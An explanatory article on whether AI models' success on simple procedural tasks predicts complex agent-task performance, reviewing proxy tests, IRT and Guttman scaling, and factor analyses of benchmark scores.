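# Does Competence on Simple Procedural Tasks Predict Complex Task Performance in AI?

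## What does it mean for simple tasks to predict complex ones?

Evaluators measure an AI model by giving it tasks and counting how many it gets right. Some tasks take seconds and cost less than a cent, while others run for hours, and a full set of these can cost thousands of dollars. A common assumption is that abilities come in an order, so a model that can do complex tasks must also be able to do simple ones, and a few small tests will show which models can do the complex tasks. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, has tools for checking that assumption in people, and researchers now apply them to language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

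A letter-deletion puzzle can serve as an example of a simple task, and fixing a software bug as an example of a complex one. The puzzle comes from *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024), a collection of problems whose instructions state the whole method of solution. The model receives a string of letters and a list of letters to delete, one per step, and has to write out the string after every deletion. For example, deleting c, u, h, k, d, o, h and m in turn from "hchouumkd" takes eight steps and leaves "u". The puzzles run from two steps to 25 and differ only in length. Solving them takes no search for a method and hardly any knowledge beyond English and the alphabet.

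*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that spent 45 steps on a bug in a real code repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. A function that should have returned a file path with forward slashes returned one with backslashes. By step 20 the system had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it fixed the bug by changing one line of the source code, and it spent the remaining steps on further tests. The edit was easy, but most of the work before it went into finding out what was wrong and where, and no instruction laid out those steps in advance.

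Deleting ten letters in order and fixing a bug in a repository both take a chain of small operations, and losing track would spoil either. A model that can't delete the letters therefore seems unlikely to fix the bug, but it is far less obvious that a model that can delete them will fix it.

### Two senses of "procedural"

The word "procedural" has two meanings in this field, and the letter puzzle fits both. A *procedural task* is one that the solver completes by applying stated rules step by step, such as sorting a list or updating a counter. A *procedurally generated test* is one whose instances come from a program that takes a random seed and difficulty settings and produces a new question with its answer. Fujisawa and colleagues wrote a generator that produced 240 examples for each of 23 kinds of puzzle, 5,520 in all, and could produce more on demand.

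A task can require following rules without being generated by a program, as with a page of long-division sums that a teacher wrote by hand. A program can also generate tasks that require more than following given rules. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues wrote generators for small tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, on the hypothesis that long autonomous work depends on these traits. A test of adaptability can't supply a complete list of rules, or it would no longer test adaptability. So if generated tests predict success on long tasks, that isn't yet evidence that rule-following does, because the tests may measure something else.

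### Four claims

"Simple tasks predict complex ones" can mean any of four things:

- *Necessity*: a model that fails the simple task also fails the complex one. Put the other way round, every model that passes the complex task passes the simple one.
- *Sufficiency*: a model that passes the simple task also passes the complex one.
- *Ranking*: the simple test puts models in the same order as the complex test.
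- *Score forecast*: the simple test gives the actual score on the complex test, to within some stated error.

Imagine 20 models that each attempt one simple task and one complex task, with these results:

| | Pass complex | Fail complex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass simple | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Fail simple | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Among these models, passing the simple task is necessary but not sufficient for passing the complex one. All six models that fail the simple task also fail the complex one, but only six of the 14 that pass the simple task (43%) pass the complex one.

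The correlation between the two results is also 0.43. For pass-or-fail data, one multiplies the two counts where the results agree, subtracts the product of the two counts where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals: (6 × 6 − 8 × 0) / √(14 × 6 × 6 × 14) = 36/84. The match with the 43% share is a coincidence that occurs because as many models pass both tasks as fail both. Adding 20 more weak models that fail both tasks would leave the share at 43% but raise the correlation to 0.57, even though the tasks are the same. A correlation therefore depends on which models are in the sample, and including many very weak ones will inflate it.

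To measure how well the simple task ranks models, we can pair each model that passed the complex task with each that failed it, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 pairs. The simple task ranks the model that passed the complex task higher in 36 pairs and lower in none. In the other 48, both models passed the simple task, so they tie.

The simple task is even worse as a forecast. Predicting that every model that passes the simple task will also pass the complex one produces eight errors in 20, while ignoring the simple task and predicting that every model will fail produces six. The simple result is still informative, because a pass raises a model's chance on the complex task from 30% to 43% and a failure lowers it to zero, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome.

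All six models in this table that passed the complex task also passed the simple one, but six is too few to be confident that passing the simple task is necessary. Even if one in five models that pass the complex task would fail the simple one, a sample of six would contain no exceptions about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The pattern also doesn't prove that the complex task draws on the simple skill, because bigger models may be better at both.

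### Scores, correlations and held-out models

An *item* is one question or task instance with its own score, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of items. An *agent* is a system that uses tools, makes decisions one after another in a loop, and determines for itself how to do the task. This definition comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that runs the loop and manages the tools. An *agent benchmark* is one that a model works through as an agent, over many steps; the repository bug would be a typical item. A *proxy test* is a cheap test that stands in for an expensive one, called its *target*.

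Models are usually scored on accuracy, the share of items they answer correctly. The US standards agency NIST points out that accuracy can be used to measure either how well a model does on the test items themselves or how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. People who use a test to make predictions normally care about the second.

Suppose now that five models take a proxy test and its target, with these invented scores in percent:

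| Model | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 5 |
| D | 80 | 10 |
| E | 90 | 40 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Here it is 0.82. *Rank correlation* uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's version applies the Pearson formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores, and it equals 1 here because both tests put the five models in the same order. Kendall's version takes the number of pairs of models that the two tests order the same way, subtracts the number they order oppositely, and divides by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a Kendall value of 0.80 means that the tests order 90% of pairs the same way.

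Evaluators can learn little about the size of forecast errors from a high correlation of either kind, so they use the *mean absolute error*, the average gap between forecast and actual score across models, ignoring sign. The best-fitting straight line through these five models (by least squares) has a mean absolute error of 7.2 points.

That figure is too optimistic because the line was fitted to the same scores it predicts. *Held-out prediction* means forecasting the scores of models that were not used to fit the predictor. With small samples, the most common form is *leave-one-out testing*, which removes one model, fits the line to the rest, forecasts the missing model's score, and repeats this for every model. The mean absolute error then nearly doubles, to 13.9 points. Most of the increase comes from model E. A line fitted to models A through D forecasts 11.5% for E, 28.5 points below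 its true score of 40%. The forecast still correctly ranks E first, because 11.5% is higher than any other model's score. E is also the model an evaluator would most want to know about, since the newest and strongest model is usually the one nobody has tested.

A model held out for testing has to be excluded from every step that builds the predictor, including the choice of items. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) use data from 14 models to pick 100 items, from a pool of nearly 60,000, that forecast agent scores. With that many items, some will track 14 scores by luck alone, so they repeat both the selection and the fitting with each model left out. They also use separate predictors for forecasting scores and for choosing the stronger of two models.

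The gap between ranking and score forecast also appears in real data. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to recover full results on eight agent benchmarks from a subset of each benchmark's tasks. With the best method of choosing tasks, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 however he split the agents between fitting and testing. He measured the score forecasts with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than giving every agent the average score, and negative for anything worse. R² was 0.90 when he held out one agent at a time, 0.65 when he held out all agents sharing a scaffold, and 0.54 when he held out a random fifth of the agents. On Online Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, holding out a scaffold pushed R² below zero while the rank correlation remained above 0.90. Because the subsets came from the target benchmarks themselves,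 these results don't show that a *simpler* task would rank agents as well, but they do show that a ranking can stay accurate when score forecasts fail.

### Why evaluators want cheap tests

Proxy tests attract interest mostly because they cost less to run. Song and colleagues estimated the cost per item of testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. On four agent benchmarks, it ranged from $0.38, for questions that require web browsing and other tools, to $1.89, for software bugs whose reports include images. They also estimated the cost of 19 single-turn tests, in which the model just answers a question. Sixteen of these cost less than two cents per item, including 12 that cost less than one cent, and the other three cost between five and 12 cents. Agent benchmarks cost more because every step an agent takes requires at least one call to the model, and one task can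 take dozens of steps.

A benchmark multiplies that by hundreds of items. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real repositories, cost between $715 and $935 for three leading models, at prices Shi and colleagues looked up in June 2026. A team tuning an agent pays again after every change. The cost also varies widely with the model and the scaffold. In the agent runs Ndzomga collected, a single SWE-bench Verified task cost between $0.08 and $32.

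According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each. Repeating every run eight times, to see how far the results vary by chance, would cost about $320,000. Evaluators have cut the cost of single-turn benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 by using fewer items, with nearly the same ranking, but Hugging Face puts the saving for agent benchmarks at a factor of 2 to 3.5. This makes it appealing to build a proxy from a different and much cheaper kind of task. Song and colleagues, for example, used 100 single-turn items to forecast agent scores to within about four points on average.

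Safety evaluators are also short of time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some say they now get days with a new model before its release instead of weeks, and that caps on their access rule out large tests. Difficult tests can be expensive just to build. The head of one evaluation company described a request for a cybersecurity benchmark made of serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, which sells for $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

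They also want to know about a dangerous ability before a model has it in full, because once a model can carry out a harmful task from start to finish, a test of that task comes too late to serve as a warning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. When Google updates a model it has already assessed, the framework allows lighter tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the new version is still below the level.

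These uses depend on different claims. An evaluator who wants to save money by skipping the weakest models needs only necessity, meaning that a model must pass the simple task to be able to do the complex one. In the 20-model example, running the complex task on just the 14 models that passed the simple one saves six runs and misses no model that can do the complex task. Choosing between two models requires a correct ranking. An alert threshold needs something closer to a score forecast, and the forecast must hold for a model stronger than any in the data, where the line through A to D went wrong. Clearing a model because it did badly on a light test also relies on necessity, but more than money is at stake, because a model that fails the light test and can still do the dangerous task would be cleared. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators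 to write down whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about, is merely related to it, or predicts an outcome. It leaves whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice as an open research question.

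## How can one test whether abilities form an order?

If passing each item in a list that runs from easy to hard requires passing every easier one, a model's total score is enough to work out which items it passed. A model with three passes, for example, must have passed the three easiest. The sociologist Louis Guttman described scales with this property in 1944, after US Army researchers had used them to study soldiers' morale. His scale is the strictest version of the idea that abilities come in an order, and later statistical models relax it.

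### Guttman's scale

Suppose five models take five items, which the test's author sorted from easy to hard before anyone took the test:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total | Ideal pattern | Cells that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11111 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 11110 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11100 | 2 |
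| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11000 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10000 | 2 |

Models V and W fit the scale. Model X passed three items, so it should have passed items 1 to 3, but it failed item 3 and passed item 4. Failing an easier item while passing a harder one is an *order violation*. Models Y and Z have one each. Each violation in this table puts two cells out of place, so six of the 25 cells differ from the ideal pattern. The *coefficient of reproducibility*, the share of cells that match the pattern, is 1 − 6/25 = 0.76, below the customary minimum of 0.90 for a Guttman scale.

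The figure depends on how one counts errors. Guttman drew a line through each row wherever it left the fewest errors. In model X's row, a line after item 2 leaves only the pass on item 4 out of place, so the row has one error under his rule instead of two. The whole table then has three errors and a reproducibility of 0.88. But a line after item 4 also leaves one error in that row, so the rule doesn't determine where to draw the line. Linacre (1992), in *Stochastic Guttman Order*, therefore prefers the rule used for the table above, which gives the same ideal pattern to all models with the same total.

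High reproducibility can also arise by chance. If 90% of models pass an easy item and 10% pass a hard one, and the two results are independent, only 1% of models will fail the easy item and pass the hard one. A sample of 50 such models has a 61% chance of containing no exceptions, which would make the easy item look necessary for the hard one. *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) proposes ways to calculate how much reproducibility chance alone would produce.

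The *coefficient of scalability* includes such a correction. It equals 1 minus the number of violations divided by the number expected from unrelated items with the same pass rates. In the table, 40% of models fail item 3 and 60% pass item 4, so if these items were unrelated, the expected number of violations between them would be 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2. The total across all ten pairs of items is 5.6. The table has three violations, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5.6 = 0.46, below the conventional minimum of 0.60. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, doubts that either coefficient is much use for judging data. When he simulated items with a fixed order, reproducibility reached 0.90 only if the test-takers differed widely in ability. Adding very weak models to a sample can therefore raise reproducibility, just as it inflates a correlation.

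### How many violations chance allows

Guttman's scale leaves no room for luck, yet a language model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that deals in probabilities. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

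A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds by about 2.7. A model three units above the item has a 95.3% chance, so it will still fail about five out of 100 items at that level. If it also passes one very hard item, each of those five failures counts as an order violation, even though the hierarchy is real.

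To find the expected number, take two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂, the second being harder. Models that pass both or fail both reveal nothing about the order, so only those that pass exactly one matter. For such a model, the odds that it passed the harder item and failed the easier one are

(1 − P₁)P₂ / (P₁(1 − P₂)) = exp(−(b₂ − b₁)).

The ability θ has cancelled out, so the odds are the same for weak and strong models. If the items are one unit apart, 27% of the models that pass exactly one of them will pass the harder one. At two units the share is 12%, and at three it is just under 5%. Roskam and Jansen (1992), in *Rasch Model derived from Consistent Stochastic Guttman Ordering*, showed the converse, that Rasch's formula follows from requiring this share to be the same for every test-taker. The Rasch model is therefore the probabilistic counterpart of Guttman's scale.

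Suppose 200 models each pass exactly one of two items that are two units apart. One would expect 24 violations, give or take five, so 27 would fit a real order but 50 would not. However, the analyst also has to estimate the distance between the items. An estimate based on these two items alone will always match the count. For example, 50 violations out of 200 would imply that the items are 1.1 units apart. With more data, one can compare weak models with strong ones, since the share of violations should be the same in both groups. One can also fit the Rasch model to a whole test, simulate thousands of data sets from the fitted model, count the violations in each, and see whether the real count is unusually high.

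Evaluators can also ask an AI model the same question many times, which would exhaust human test-takers. A model that passes an easy item on 19 of 20 attempts and a hard one on eight of 20 has its success rates in the right order. If an evaluator had run each item only once, there would have been a 2% chance (0.05 × 0.4) that the model violated the order by failing the easy item and passing the hard one. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used repetition to study the order of models on each item. They ranked six models from weakest to strongest, collected 20 answers from each to every question, and found the best-fitting sequence of success rates that never falls from a weaker model to a stronger one. They then calculated whether the real answers departed from that sequence by more than chance would explain. The same method could test the order of items for a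 given model.

### One ability, two orders

In the Rasch model, all items respond equally sharply to ability. The two-parameter model drops this restriction by giving each item a *discrimination* a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A model is equally likely to answer an easy item (a = 0.5, b = −1) and a harder one (a = 2, b = 0) correctly when 0.5(θ + 1) = 2θ, which is at θ = 1/3.

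| Ability θ | Easy item | Harder item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 12% |
| 1/3 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 82% | 98% |

A model at θ = 2 is more likely to fail the "easy" item than the "hard" one. An evaluator who ran the hard item only on models that had passed the easy one would exclude 18% of the models at this level, and nearly all of those would have passed the hard item. This happens even though a single ability determines the chance of passing each item, and higher ability always raises both chances.

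Even which item is easier on average depends on which models take the test. If three quarters of the models are at θ = −1 and the rest at θ = 2, the pass rates are 58% for the easy item and 33% for the harder one. If the proportions are swapped, the pass rates are 74% and 77%, so the order reverses. Slopes differ this much in practice. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 24 language models on logic proofs and estimated slopes of about 1.5 for one item and 2.5 for another.

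Guessing can reverse the order at the bottom of the scale. The three-parameter model, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies to language models along with the other two, adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, c would be around 0.25. A weak model at θ = −2 then has a 26% chance on a very hard question of this kind (b = 3), but a 12% chance on a much easier puzzle that requires a written answer (b = 0, no guessing), with a = 1 for both. Many procedural tasks require an exact written answer, so comparing them with multiple-choice tests will produce violations of this kind among weak models.

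A fault in the test can also look like a violation. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list wrong answer keys, faulty grading, ambiguous wording and questions that draw on an unintended skill. If the key is wrong, strong models may answer an easy item correctly and be marked wrong. Evaluators should therefore read the item before concluding that a model lacks a simple skill.

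### Invariant item ordering

Psychometricians say that a test has *invariant item ordering* if an item that is harder than another for one test-taker is harder for all of them, apart from ties. Plotted against ability, the items' success curves may then touch but never cross. Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark (2025), in *Assumptions and Properties of Two-Level Nonparametric Item Response Theory Models*, set out the assumptions behind it. The first three are common to most IRT models:

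- One ability underlies all the items.
- Among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item gives no clue about success on another (*local independence*).
- The chance of success never falls as ability rises (*monotonicity*).

With pass-or-fail items, these three assumptions are enough to order the test-takers, in the sense that those with higher total scores have higher ability on average. The Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models all satisfy them. Ordering the items takes a fourth assumption, invariant item ordering. The Rasch model guarantees it because its curves all have the same slope. The two-parameter model doesn't, because two curves with different slopes must cross somewhere. The three-parameter model doesn't guarantee it either.

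An analyst who picks a statistical model has therefore decided, before looking at the data, whether items form an order. According to *Do items order?* (2020), the Rasch model implies that items must order, and the two-parameter model implies that they never do. The second claim is a little strong in practice, because two items' curves can cross at an ability far beyond that of any real test-taker. For example, an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = −2 crosses one with a = 1.1 and b = 2 only at ability θ = 42. The relevant test is whether curves cross within the range of abilities that AI models have.

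Koopman and colleagues describe a check that needs no formula for the curves. It compares two items after grouping the models by their total score on all the other items. If the order is invariant, the item with the lower pass rate overall should also have the lower pass rate in every group, apart from chance variation. With 30 models and five groups, though, each pass rate would come from about six models, so the check would detect only the largest reversals.

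Partial credit makes a fixed order even harder to guarantee. In *Nonparametric polytomous IRT models for invariant item ordering*, Sijtsma and Hemker (1998) examined models for items with several score levels and found that only two of the parametric models guarantee a fixed order. One of their counterexamples has two items worth up to two points each, the first with steps at −1 and 1 on the ability scale and the second with steps at −2 and 2. Test-takers below zero do better on the second item and those above zero do better on the first, even though all the steps have the same slope. Agent benchmarks that award partial scores could have the same problem.

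### Counting dimensions

The models so far assume a single ability. To test that assumption, analysts usually start from a *correlation matrix*, a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. *Principal component analysis* rescales each test to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across AI systems, with the squared weights adding up to 1. That sum is the first component, and its variance is the first *eigenvalue* of the matrix. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

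If four tests all correlate at 0.8 with one another, the eigenvalues are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first component covers 85% of the variance. If the tests instead form two pairs, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 across pairs, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2. All correlations are still positive and the first component covers 55% of the variance, but there are clearly two dimensions.

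*Factor analysis* instead splits each test's variance into a part shared with other tests and a part of its own, which includes noise. It then tries to explain the correlations by the shared part. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their *loadings*, which are their correlations with the factor. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. One factor can't explain the two-pair example. If it could, the product of the two within-pair correlations would equal the product of two cross-pair correlations that cover the same four tests, because both would equal the product of all four loadings. The first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.04.

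With real data, the analyst has to decide which eigenvalues are large enough to count. An old rule keeps those above 1, the average. But in a small sample, even unrelated tests correlate a little by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. *Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with those from data that have no structure. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes a widely used version that shuffles each test's scores among the test-takers separately. Each test keeps its spread of scores but loses its connection to the others. After many shuffles, the analyst keeps the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds most of those from the shuffled data, then moves on to the second. Horn's threshold was the average of the simulated values, according to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), and later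 users raised it to the 95th percentile.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to nine language models and six benchmarks, with 10,000 shuffles. The first eigenvalue was 3.73, well above the shuffled data's 95th percentile of 2.91. The second was 1.49, which the old rule would have kept, but it fell below its own 95th percentile of 1.92. This is weak evidence against a second dimension, because the six eigenvalues must add up to 6. After the first, only 2.27 remained for the other five, and the second would have needed 85% of that to pass.

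Single pass-or-fail items need a different comparison. If ten of 100 models pass both an easy and a hard item, 80 pass only the easy one, and ten fail both, the items form a perfect Guttman scale, but their correlation is just 0.11. Pass-or-fail items correlate best with items of similar difficulty, so a single ability can produce what looks like one factor for easy items and another for hard ones. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found this effect in a study of 24 models and 391 questions. Unrelated questions would have given a largest eigenvalue of about 25, but when he simulated models with only one skill, the *second* eigenvalue was typically 28. Comparing against unrelated questions would therefore have suggested a second skill where there was none, so he used the one-skill simulations as his baseline. This test can still miss a real second skill.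 When he added one to 125 of the questions, at half the strength of the first, the test found it in only about a fifth of the simulated data sets.

### One dimension is not a fixed order

Finding that items measure one dimension does not establish that they have a fixed order of difficulty. The items whose curves cross at θ = 1/3 depend on a single ability, but which one is harder depends on the model.

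Tasks can also form a perfect order when they depend on more than one ability. Suppose that one task requires only careful rule-following, and another requires both careful rule-following and the ability to diagnose a fault. Every model that passes the second task also passes the first, even if the two abilities are unrelated across models. Someone who saw only the order might wrongly conclude that both tasks measure a single skill, and that models good at the first task are close to passing the second.

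The two findings therefore bear on different claims. If all items depend on one ability and the chance of success rises with it, a simple test and a complex one should rank models in the same order, as long as both have enough items of suitable difficulty. Whether success on simple tasks is necessary for success on complex ones depends on the order of the items, which a large first eigenvalue doesn't establish. Neither finding is enough to forecast a score, because that also requires knowing how the chance of success changes with ability in the relevant range.

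### Where AI models break the assumptions

Psychometricians developed these methods for large groups of people who each take a test separately. AI models differ from such groups in at least three ways.

AI models are not independent of one another, because developers build new models from old ones and train many of them on much the same text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses models' weights to detect which ones share an origin, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) shows that a model's lineage helps predict its benchmark scores. Near-copies therefore add little evidence. In the first section's 20-model example, a sample of six had a 26% chance of missing exceptions to necessity that occur in one model in five. If the six were really three pairs of near-copies, that chance would rise to 51%. Krakauer also points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones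 are good at everything, so tests can correlate because of release dates even if they have little else in common.

A few unusual models can also create a dimension. In Ali's data, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. After he corrected for letter preferences, a faint sign of further structure remained, but it disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of closely related models.

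The items may not be independent either, even though a language model usually starts afresh on each question. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain that problems of the same type can share a hidden structure, so a model will solve most of them or fail most of them depending on whether it has learned that structure. Procedurally generated tests are especially prone to this. If a generator produces 240 versions of one puzzle and a single trick solves them all, they provide little more information than one item repeated many times. A common check is the Q₃ statistic, the correlation between two items after removing what ability predicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the threshold by simulating data with independent items, so that only 5% of pairs exceed it by chance.

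Finally, there are usually too few models to test for an order. One of the human data sets that Hardy and colleagues used has 7,780 people and 31 items, whereas AI data sets tend to have more items than test-takers. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists 48 models and 12,257 questions for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 14 agents and 812 tasks for WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. Each agent combines a model with a scaffold, so its estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold.

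Estimating an item's properties more precisely requires testing more models, because adding items only improves the estimates of the models' abilities. With 24 independent models, an item's pass rate has a standard error of up to ten percentage points, so items of similar difficulty can easily end up in the wrong order. Fitting the two-parameter model to 24 models and 400 items means estimating 824 quantities, with each item's difficulty and discrimination based on only 24 pass-or-fail results. Arkoudas and Batzoglou stabilize their estimates by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely, but they warn that estimates of discrimination remain especially fragile. Discrimination determines whether two items' curves cross.

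## Do AI test scores reflect one ability or several?

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. When a single statistical dimension accounts for most of that shared variation, psychometricians call it a *general factor*. If AI test scores have a strong general factor, a simple test could rank models on complex work even when the two tasks seem to have little in common. Most researchers have looked for one using scores on whole benchmarks, because an average over hundreds of items is far less noisy than a pass or fail on a single item.

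Two early studies had different results. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Scores on the tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, and the factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement instead of intelligence. For comparison, Krakauer puts the first component of human cognitive tests at 40–60% of the variance.

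### One leaderboard, two tests

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. One company, Artificial Analysis, runs every test on the leaderboard in the same way. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

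Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. Zhu calls the other four economic because they imitate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare pieces of professional work. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent talks to a simulated user and has to leave a database in the correct state.

All pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component explained 79.4% of the total variance, with an eigenvalue of 9.53. The second eigenvalue was only 0.91. Parallel analysis kept a single factor because 0.91 is well below 1.57, the value that random data of the same size would exceed only one time in 20.

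Zhu also reports that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the *common* variance, the part that benchmarks share. This figure is less robust. He computed it from a three-factor model because with one factor it would be 100% by definition. It rose to 90.2% when he kept one configuration per model and to 94.5% when he used ranks instead of scores.

He then ran two tests of whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. In the first, he checked whether they form a separate factor. Under the rule he had set in advance, they don't, because there is only one factor. When he extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But a test of broad knowledge loaded on that factor more heavily than two of the economic benchmarks did, and the factors correlated with one another at up to 0.72.

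In the second test, Zhu predicted each of the 12 economic benchmarks from the other 11, summarised either as a plain average or as three factors. He used four fifths of the configurations to learn how each summary relates to the missing benchmark, then predicted the benchmark scores of the remaining fifth. The average explained 77% of the variance in those scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

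The three factors predicted scores better than the plain average only with linear methods. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the plain average did better on all four benchmarks. These methods also made larger errors than the linear ones, so their results are weak evidence against a gain from using three factors. The gain isn't specific to economic work, because it was slightly larger on average across the eight other benchmarks.

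The scores therefore contain some information that a single number doesn't capture, even though no second factor qualifies under the usual rule. That rule is strict here, because the second factor would have had to explain 64% of the variance left over from the first.

None of this shows that *simple* tests can forecast scores on agent work, because when Zhu held out one agent benchmark, the others stayed among the predictors. The predictors for Terminal-Bench v2.1 included another selection of Terminal-Bench tasks. Zhu did not withhold all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a stricter test.

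### Why studies count different numbers of factors

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed far more models, 4,395 from a public leaderboard. He found five factors in their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one, which explained 75% of the variance.

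| Study | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and a threshold for total variance | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
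| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |

Sample size explains part of the spread. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than unrelated tests would produce by chance, and that threshold is higher when there are few models. It would be about 1.8 for 12 tests and 96 models, but about 1.1 for 19 tests and 4,395 models. A weak second factor could therefore be rejected in a sample like Zhu's and kept in one like Kearns'.

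The number of factors also depends on the rule used to choose it, as the last two rows show. The Bayesian information criterion adds a factor whenever doing so improves the fit by more than a set penalty, and when tests correlate this strongly, even a tiny factor can improve it enough. The rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 is also lenient. It would keep more than a dozen factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 unrelated benchmarks.

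Other researchers use different criteria to choose the number of factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which analyzes individual questions, chooses three because that structure stayed stable when the data were split at random. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statistical models with one to 12 dimensions and selects four. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to the data. It argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to build one for people.

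Test scores can also reflect both one general ability and several more specific ones. Psychologists usually describe human intelligence as a hierarchy, with general ability at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it. Three factors that correlate at around 0.7 fit this structure.

The subject labels on benchmark questions don't necessarily match those narrower abilities. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. If the areas drew on separate abilities, questions from the same area should have similar patterns of right and wrong answers across models. Area explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns. In simulations where models had a single ability,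 area explained 3.1% on average and more than 4.2% one time in 20.

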